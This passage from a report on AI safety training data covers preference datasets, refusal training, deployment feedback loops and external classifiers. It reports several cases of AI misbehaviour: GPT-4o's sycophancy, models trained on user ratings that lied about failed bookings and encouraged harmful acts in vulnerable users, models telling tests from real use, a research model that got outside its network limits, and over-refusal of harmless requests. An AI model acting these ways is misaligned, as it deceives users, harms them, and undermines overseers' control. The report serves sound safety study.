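The labels apply to the prompt and answer together, so a refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe. Annotators also rank two answers when both are unsafe, such as a plan for an armed uprising and a plan for protests based on false rumours. Of the 265,200 labelled prompt-answer pairs, 46% are unsafe, and nearly three quarters of those are labelled moderate.

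GPT-4 first labelled every item and explained its reasoning. The 28 human annotators then made their decisions with its analysis on screen. GPT-4 checked 20% of each finished batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 80% of those items passed. Human inspectors checked another 10% and required 85% to pass, and the researchers checked 5% to 10%.

Any two of the groups involved (GPT-4, annotators, inspectors, the project manager and researchers) agreed between 82.3% and 88.2% of the time. In the earlier Safe RLHF project, human annotators agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. The two projects may have measured agreement differently, and showing everyone GPT-4's opinion first could make their judgments more consistent without making them more accurate.

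Mild harms remained hard to detect even with these labels. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the dataset distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but it identified only 47% of the minor cases, compared with 85% of the moderate ones.

### Sizes and costs

Most of the figures below come from Touvron and colleagues, who listed Meta's collection beside the public datasets they used. The last two rows are newer. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built their dataset from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

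| Dataset | Comparisons | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, for Llama 2-Chat | 1,418,091 | Helpfulness and safety in conversations |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | Forum answers, ranked by votes |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | Summaries |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | Helpfulness in conversations |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | Forum answers, ranked by votes |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | Harmlessness in conversations |
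| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | Machine-generated answers |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | Answers researched on the web |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2025) | 166,800 | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| WorldPM (2025) | about 15 million | Forum answers, ranked by votes |

In 2023, Meta's collection was nearly as large as all the public datasets it listed combined, and most of the public comparisons were forum votes. The only harmlessness data on the list was Anthropic's 43,966 comparisons. PKU-SafeRLHF has since added more than three times that many comparisons that include harmlessness. Open developers therefore have more safety comparisons than they did in 2023, though they still have less data than the companies.

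Proprietary developers have made some of their data public. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons along with its own, and saw no sign that the public datasets made its reward models worse. Ji and colleagues describe their dataset as relatively small compared with those of commercial organisations, but don't say how large those are.

Few developers publish what they pay for human judgments. Ji and colleagues estimate that they paid their annotators $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, against a local minimum wage of $3.69. For 28 people working 40 hours a week, that is roughly $9,000 to $10,000 a week, excluding management and GPT-4 fees. Meta mentions significant annotation resources but gives no cost. Assuming each of its comparisons took five to ten minutes at $9 an hour, the wages would total $1.1 million to $2.1 million, though this is only an order-of-magnitude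 estimate. A large company could easily afford that, but most university groups could not.

### What more comparisons do for a reward model

Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of the preference data they collected each week. Larger models and more data both improved accuracy, which was still rising when they had used all the data. They argue that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model.

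The largest test of this kind used forum votes instead of paid judgments. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, paired answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million such pairs and tested them on 12 other datasets. The results depended on the type of test:

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent text with a factual error or an answer that misses the question, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
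- On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement. The researchers' explanation is that their models paid less attention to style as they grew, whereas some of the judges behind these tests liked longer or richer answers.

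This supports part of the data hypothesis, because more data makes a reward model harder to exploit with fluent but wrong answers. But none of the tests in the first two groups involves harmful requests. A company's safety policy also resembles the third group in that it reflects a particular organisation's decisions. Even millions of votes from programmers and mathematicians won't show what medical advice Anthropic or Meta allows its models to give.

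The source of the data can matter as much as the amount. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 76.7% with Stack Exchange data, 66.1% with Quora data and 59.5% with Reddit data. It scored 75.0% with pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone, though those questions have nothing to do with harm.

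Training a model on forum data first can also make a small amount of human data more useful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. Starting from the forum-trained model improved many results by more than 5%. The benefit was larger when human data was scarce, with some results improving by more than 10%. An open project can therefore use public votes to make up for part of a shortage of paid judgments.

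Ji and colleagues also found a large difference between datasets. They trained three models on separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings from PKU-SafeRLHF and from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from a sibling project. The version of one model, Alpaca2, trained on BeaverTails beat the original on harmlessness in 63.8% of comparisons, while the version trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat it in 94.0%. When Alpaca2 was trained on single overall preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF instead, the figure was 88.6%. PKU-SafeRLHF has an advantage beyond better labels, because the same three models wrote its answers.

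### Meta's experiment with the amount of safety data

Only one of these projects varied the amount of safety data while holding the rest fixed. Touvron and colleagues combined about 900,000 helpfulness examples with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 model on each mixture and scored the resulting models with Meta's two reward models.

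With more safety data, the average safety score rose substantially and very unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest helpfulness didn't fall because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. A developer with 10,000 helpfulness examples might not get the same result.

One of their examples shows a less favourable side. A user who is going to take part in a comedy roast asks for some "hilariously spicy" insults:

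| Share of safety data | Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Writes crude insults | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Writes milder insults, with a warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | Objects, then offers gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Refuses and gives general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Refuses and gives general advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Nearly all of the safety gain came with the first quarter of the safety data. On one request that many people would consider harmless, adding more data made the model less helpful and almost no safer. False refusals also became more common as Meta added safety data, both on ordinary prompts and on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The model even became warier of a dessert called "sex in a pan".

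The experiment has two limitations as a test of the data hypothesis. Meta's safety reward model, which scored the answers, was trained on Meta's safety data, so a model trained on more of that data would tend to get higher scores from it. And each model was fine-tuned only once, so the experiment doesn't show how the amount of data affects a full, multi-round RLHF pipeline. It does show that more safety data makes a model more cautious, and that the added caution is not always an improvement.

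### How little data refusal needs

Newer work suggests that a model which already has some safety training needs very little data to refuse plainly harmful requests. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, started from the observation that reasoning models often comply with harmful requests although they can recognise the harm. Their method has the model write its own safety data:

1. Put an instruction in front of each harmful prompt saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse, and collect the model's reasoning and answers.
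2. Collect its answers to harmless prompts without the instruction.
3. Discard any answer that Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, does not accept.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers, with the instruction removed.

Nobody compares answers or writes examples by hand. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while average accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a proportionally smaller drop in harmful answers, from 68.4% to 40.4%, and its reasoning accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

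The instruction is essential. When Lee and colleagues collected answers without it, keeping a prompt only if all five of the model's answers were safe, Qwen3-8B became no safer. If each answer is safe with probability α, a prompt survives this filter with probability α⁵. The filter therefore keeps 77% of the prompts that the model answers safely 95% of the time, but only 3% of those it answers safely half the time. The resulting training data consists mostly of requests the model already refuses.

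Lee and colleagues have a mathematical argument for why self-written data might do less damage to reasoning than a stronger model's answers. Let p be the original model, α the probability that the guard accepts its answer to a prompt, and p⁺ the model's own distribution of accepted answers. For any set of training answers r that all pass the guard,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the divergence needed to make the model safe. If the guard accepts one answer in ten, this term is log 10, or about 2.3. The second term is zero only if the training answers match the model's own acceptable ones, so using another model's answers usually increases the divergence. The refusal instruction also adds some, though Lee and colleagues derive a limit on how much. A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its reasoning ability. But consistent with this analysis, Qwen3-1.7B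 lost 22.6 percentage points on reasoning in an experiment that trained it on safety data from a similarly sized DeepSeek model.

A small number of answers from a stronger model can still work well for safety training. STAR-1, one of the methods in the comparison, uses 1,000 selected examples from a larger model. On DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average of three harm rates and one over-refusal rate from 39.1% to 13.6%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 19.1%. However, STAR-1 also reduced reasoning performance by about three percentage points and raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 12.0%.

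Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe OPSA, a different way for a model to learn from itself, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The model being trained answers each prompt without any special instruction. A frozen copy of the original model is given the same answer, along with an instruction to refuse, or to help if the prompt is harmless. At each token (a word or piece of a word), training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's.

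The two differ most in the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". This helps explain why a model can learn to refuse from so little data, because much of what it has to learn is how to begin a response.

Across five models, OPSA averaged 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on the combined safety score and 3.0 points higher on reasoning accuracy. Compared with the original models, OPSA raised average reasoning accuracy from 84.0% to 86.6% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 51.7% to 48.0% for Qwen3-0.6B.

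Fu and colleagues also trained three models with only 96 harmful prompts, plus 96 to 960 harmless ones. The table sets those results beside the ones from the full set of 40,000 prompts:

| Model | Training prompts | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (WildBenign) | Harmless but dangerous-looking requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 83.2% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
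| | 96 harmful | 5.1% | 23.5% | 9.3% |
| | Full set | 4.4% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 63.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | 96 harmful | 9.3% | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| | Full set | 0.3% | 20.8% | 2.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | None | 88.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| | 96 harmful | 34.7% | 16.5% | 9.3% |
| | Full set | 25.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% |

Training on 96 harmful prompts was enough for most of the drop in harmful answers in all three models, but it also made them refuse many harmless requests. Training on the full set cut those refusals on WildBenign by about half or more in two of the models and made little difference in Qwen3-1.7B. The figures for 96 prompts are averages over different mixtures and vary widely. They also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat too favorable. Still, they suggest that a few examples can teach a model to refuse, and that much of the value of more data is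 in teaching it not to refuse harmless requests.

The wording of the instruction mattered more than the number of prompts. With 96 harmful prompts and a mild one-sentence instruction, Qwen3-0.6B still answered 73.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5.1% under a strict instruction that ruled out partial answers and academic discussion. The training algorithm matters too. Fu and colleagues reproduced ThinkSafe but updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. Their Qwen3-0.6B answered 7.6% of HarmBench requests, compared with the 40.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, although the two teams' evaluations also differed.

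Plain harmful requests are easier for a model to refuse than jailbreaks. After OPSA training, at least one jailbreak from a human-written collection still worked on Qwen3-8B for 61.6% of 159 harmful behaviours.

These results are evidence against the idea that an open-weight model answers harmful requests because its developer couldn't obtain enough preference data. A university group removed most of that behaviour from three small models with fewer than 100 harmful prompts. The results don't show that human judgments are unnecessary, though. Both methods bring out knowledge that the model already has, and both papers warn that the methods may fail where that knowledge is missing. The knowledge may well have come from earlier training on human judgments, including judgments that another developer paid for.

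### Machine judgments and the supply of human ones

If machines can judge harmlessness as well as people can, a large stock of human judgments is worth less. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between the two answers in Meta's test comparisons. It agreed with the human annotators on 58.1% of the safety pairs, compared with 64.5% for Meta's safety reward model. Training on a particular group's judgments evidently made the reward model better than a general-purpose judge at predicting them, though both figures are low because so many of the pairs were close.

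GPT-4 did better in the PKU-SafeRLHF project, which had a clearer policy and a narrower task. It agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the paid annotators. The annotators had seen GPT-4's analysis before deciding, so the two results are not independent. Still, GPT-4 seems about as reliable as a trained annotator at applying the researchers' written policy.

Agreement between human and machine labels doesn't show which kind of feedback trains the safer model. In OpenAI's test of rule-based rewards, human safety judgments led to fewer unsafe answers, while machine-applied rules led to fewer needless refusals. Someone also has to write the rules, and a developer can't rely on a machine judge to decide whether a comedy roast should be allowed.

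The case for human preference data is stronger when a developer can keep collecting it than when it has only a fixed dataset. A public dataset records judgments on the answers of particular models. PKU-SafeRLHF compares answers from three small Llama-based models, and a developer with a newer model can't easily send its answers to the same 28 annotators. Meta could collect new comparisons every week, and a company with a popular product can also ask its users. Most open projects can do neither, so their human data becomes less representative of their models' behaviour with each round of training.

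Synthetic judgments fill much of this gap. A guard model can assess new answers at any time, and OPSA compares the model with a copy of itself on whatever it currently writes, so neither needs a standing team of annotators. But synthetic judgments tie open projects to other developers' decisions about what counts as harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF relies on GPT-4's labels, and ThinkSafe can teach a model only as much caution as Meta's Llama Guard can detect.

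## How user traffic shapes the next model

A company that runs a popular chatbot steadily collects prompts its own staff would not have thought of, along with users' reactions to the answers. According to the deployment hypothesis, the company can use this data to find and fix failures that testing missed. Some fixes, such as new filters or account bans, don't change the model. Changing its weights is a longer process that starts with logged conversations and ends with a retrained model.

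Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in detail, covering 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main goal was to get people to chat more, but a developer could use most of the same steps to make a model safer.

### From conversation to retrained model

The developer first has to decide whose conversations it may use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI, using conversations only from people whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and API traffic, and software removed identifying information before the analysis. Such a sample could therefore miss a failure that occurs mainly in business software.

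Meta also checks conversations for personal identifiers and unsafe content before annotators see them. The remaining traffic is far too large to use in full, so Meta's software groups similar prompts and discards near-duplicates. It then adjusts the sample so that at least 10% comes from the first turn of a conversation and no single character accounts for more than 3%.

For reinforcement learning, Meta wants prompts that the current model handles badly. It first picked those with the lowest reward scores, but long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so role play and romance were over-represented fourfold. Meta then switched to prompts on which the model's answers varied most in score.

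Annotators then read the selected conversations or chat with a character themselves. They rank alternative responses and rewrite poor ones. Meta always asks them to record whether a response refuses a reasonable request and whether it repeats a stock phrase.

Training starts with SFT of Llama 3.1 70B on highly scored answers to recent prompts, together with safety examples and some of Llama's original training data. Meta then runs a short stage of DPO to make urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning.

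A candidate model has to pass automated tests and a red-team review before users see it. Meta then runs an A/B test, usually sending a random 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the current one for a week. If the new model replaces the current one, its conversations with users provide data for the next cycle.

### Ratings, behaviour and incident reports

A thumbs-up is the most direct feedback a user can give, but it is hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues found that users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learned to reward flattery.

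Users' behaviour provides more data than feedback buttons because users don't have to press anything. For example, Meta recorded whether people sent another message within ten minutes. Users also ask for a new answer, rephrase the question or leave. Leaving is ambiguous because people leave both when they have what they wanted and when they give up.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searches for subtler signs by having reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations, look for users who become more upset, and assess whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for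 hours. OpenAI uses sentiment only to decide which conversations to inspect, and doesn't train models to improve it.

Incident reports are the most informative kind of feedback because the user explains what happened. One ChatGPT user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make the scope clear. The code deleted entire rows, and the user then reported that all the data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem.

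But all of these signals depend on a user being unhappy, and someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to complain. A thumbs-up from that user would push training toward harmful compliance. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user had ChatGPT rewrite messages pleading for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found the conversation only because the messages mentioned the sender's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". To find harmful compliance reliably, a developer has to search for harmful content directly, regardless of how the user reacted.

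### The arithmetic of rare failures

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. A failure that affects one user in 10,000 each week would affect about 120,000 people.

Suppose testers run 10,000 conversations before release, and the failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The chance that they never see it is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. Even if they see no failures at all, they can't conclude that the rate is zero. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures solves

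(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If that were the share of users affected each week, the number would be 360,000. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million conversations without a failure.

These figures are optimistic because they equate conversations with users. If each user has ten conversations a week, a failure that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations could affect about one user in 1,000 each week. The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Testers can find some rare failures much faster by searching for them deliberately, but they have to know roughly what to look for.

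The strongest argument for the deployment hypothesis is that heavy user traffic exposes rare failures. A developer with a billion users will have many examples of a one-in-a-million failure in its logs within a week, while a university group with a few thousand test prompts will probably never see one.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta built the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025. It measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is roughly the average share of days on which a user chats, and depth is how much people chat if they chat at all. The table shows how each deployed version changed engagement in its A/B test, along with the share of responses that wrongly refused a request:

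| Version | Breadth | Depth | False refusals, internal prompts | False refusals, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 21.5% | not reported |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 19.8% | 48.8% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 16.8% | 30.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 17.7% | 28.5% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 15.5% | 26.5% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 13.0% | 14.9% |
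| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 14.6% | 20.4% |

Seven of the eight versions increased depth, although the gains for V8 and V9 were within the margin of error. False refusals of user prompts fell by more than half. Elsewhere in the paper, Nie and colleagues give a drop from over 20% to under 5%, which doesn't match their table. In conversations where testers mildly provoked the model, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. These violations include using the wrong tone and refusing to discuss permitted topics, so the rate only partly measures safety.

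Nie and colleagues do not report how often any version gave harmful answers. Their results show that a deployment loop can make a model less likely to refuse reasonable requests, but not whether the rate of harmful answers rose, fell or stayed the same.

Two of their other results are better evidence about what fresh traffic contributes. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Fresh prompts increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with old ones. This is a controlled test of one part of the deployment hypothesis, but it measured engagement rather than safety.

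Preference judgments can go out of date within months. A Meta reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's test pairs but only 57.5% of December's. After Meta added the newer data, a later reward model reached 74.2% on the December pairs.

V12 is an example of reward over-optimisation in a live product. Meta's reward model scored V12's answers higher than those from the previous version on 70.7% of user prompts but only 43.7% of internal prompts, and users chatted less. Meta then set a ceiling of 65% for these win rates. The ceiling is a rough guide at best, because V14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and still had the largest gain in breadth.

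Meta does not use predicted thumbs-up or predicted replies as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, partly because of V12 and partly because of the problems with ratings. It uses them only to help rank candidate answers for SFT. The main reward comes from trained annotators' preferences.

All of this began with an open-weight model, Llama 3.1. A company that publishes open weights can also have a popular product and use its traffic to shape the next model.

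### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI used a similar loop to make ChatGPT respond more safely to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, are at risk of suicide or self-harm, or are becoming emotionally dependent on it. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps: map the possible harms, measure them, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and adjust the product, then measure again.

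| Area | Weekly users with signs | Messages with signs | Drop in undesired answers, live traffic | Drop in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable answers in automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

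OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the proportions had stayed the same, about 630,000 of them (0.07%) would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 1.35 million (0.15%) would have had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

These conversations are hard to find even with access to all the logs. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Since only one message in 10,000 has such signs, a million messages would produce 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. A developer that wanted to retrain on these cases would need experts or a stronger model to check the flagged messages.

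More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated ChatGPT's responses, and advised on the approach. When they rated the same response, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether it was acceptable, so even expert labels contain a good deal of disagreement.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other measurements suggest. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o, whereas the live traffic figures show a 65% drop from the August 2025 version of GPT-5. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the drop from GPT-4o should be larger than 65%. The clinicians were rating deliberately difficult cases, which may account for the difference, but OpenAI's automated graders also apply the company's own definitions of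 a good answer.

The live traffic figures don't isolate the effect of retraining either, because OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. Still, all the measurements point to fewer bad answers, which makes this one of the better-documented cases of deployment feedback improving safety. OpenAI used the traffic mostly to identify and measure the problem, and the clinicians helped it decide what a good answer was. An open-weight developer could hire clinicians too, but it would have no comparable way to check the result on real users.

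In 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries" for conversations that may involve self-harm or harm to others, to address risks that become clear only over many messages. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

### Replaying traffic before release

A failure appears in the logs only after it has reached a user, so Williams and colleagues tested whether old conversations could be used before a new model's release to predict how it would behave. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

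Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which collects prompts that caused trouble in the past, was correct 54% of the time.

It was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

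Replayed real conversations also have the advantage over invented tests that models rarely recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for evaluations. It labelled replayed conversations as evaluations at close to the same rate as real ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore have fewer chances to do so.

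Replaying conversations can still miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### The GPT-4o update

User feedback helped to make an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, excessively eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

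OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also cites ChatGPT's memory of past conversations as a factor in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings, so the size of their contribution is unknown. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

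OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, and OpenAI gave the users' response more weight. The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to attract.

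By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when A/B tests look good.

Deployment therefore caused the problem and exposed it within days. A company that hosts its model can replace it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

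### Training on feedback from simulated users

Five months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer relies on user ratings alone (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and give the feedback. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users rarely compare two answers to the same prompt.

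The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence if they liked encouragement. When a flight booking failed and users reacted badly to the error, it falsely reported that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations exploitable. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

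Williams and colleagues added public safety preference data from Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF, up to 75% of the training set, but harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations barely declined. The models scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the extra data mainly made the problem harder to notice. This also casts some doubt on the data hypothesis, because a large stock of good judgments may not make up for a bad reward.

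They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in several settings, but in the booking scenario the model switched from lying to talking users out of the trip.

The experiment is limited because it used simulated users whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable. The researchers acknowledge that one of the four scenarios, in which users rate the model highly after following its harmful advice, is unrealistic. But the result for 2% of users requires only that a small minority reward bad answers, which is quite plausible for a product with a billion users.

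Another weakness of user feedback is that a model can learn to tailor its tricks to each user, a problem that paid annotation largely avoids. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, but a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### What open-weight developers can collect

Some open-weight developers also have large products. Nie and colleagues list Meta AI and DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants with millions of users. With users' consent, the developers of these services can log conversations, collect ratings and run A/B tests, just as OpenAI does. The deployment hypothesis therefore explains the safety record of DeepSeek or Meta less well than that of a university group with no product.

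Developers without a product can use public collections of conversations. To build one of these, WildChat, researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to let them publish anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat substitutes for private traffic by replaying 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Their estimates of misbehaviour in live traffic were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

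Private traffic has a fairly modest advantage for estimating how often a chatbot misbehaves in ordinary conversation. The advantage is probably larger for newer uses. WildChat predates most work with AI agents, and Williams and colleagues caution that someone would have to test separately whether public data can substitute for agent traffic. Like public preference data, WildChat also contains only reactions to old models.

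Developers learn nothing from private copies of their models unless users report a problem. If a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the conversations stay there. If a cloud company hosts the model for its customers, any logs belong to that company or its customers. The people running these copies may also have fine-tuned the model or changed its instructions, so a failure they report may not occur in the version the developer released.

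## Filters and monitoring outside the model

A company that hosts a model can screen questions, block answers, read the model's internal signals as it writes, and later close a user's account. A hosted service can therefore be safer than the same model run without these safeguards. Developers use deployment feedback to retrain the model and to improve the safeguards, but the safeguards are not products of RLHF.

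In November 2026, OpenAI explained how it combines safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, lists four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. If one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone for models still in training. For released models, it relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and investigations after the fact.

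Two of the layers operated in an incident on 20 September 2026, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Deciding to stop took far longer than stopping requires. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

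### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's researchers write rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, generate synthetic examples from the rules, and train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The method resembles Constitutional AI, which uses written rules to train the assistant itself.

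Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 2025 system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of live traffic. They also found that a classifier that could not see the question misclassified some harmful answers as harmless. Their replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the question and answer together, which made the system harder to fool but increased its computation by half.

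To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It checks everything and passes only what looks suspicious to the second classifier, so many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage. If the first classifier costs a third as much to run as the second and passes on 10% of the traffic, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the cost of running the second on everything. Newer models and more efficient software made the actual saving larger.

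In the final version, a linear probe replaces the cheap classifier. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe turns them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

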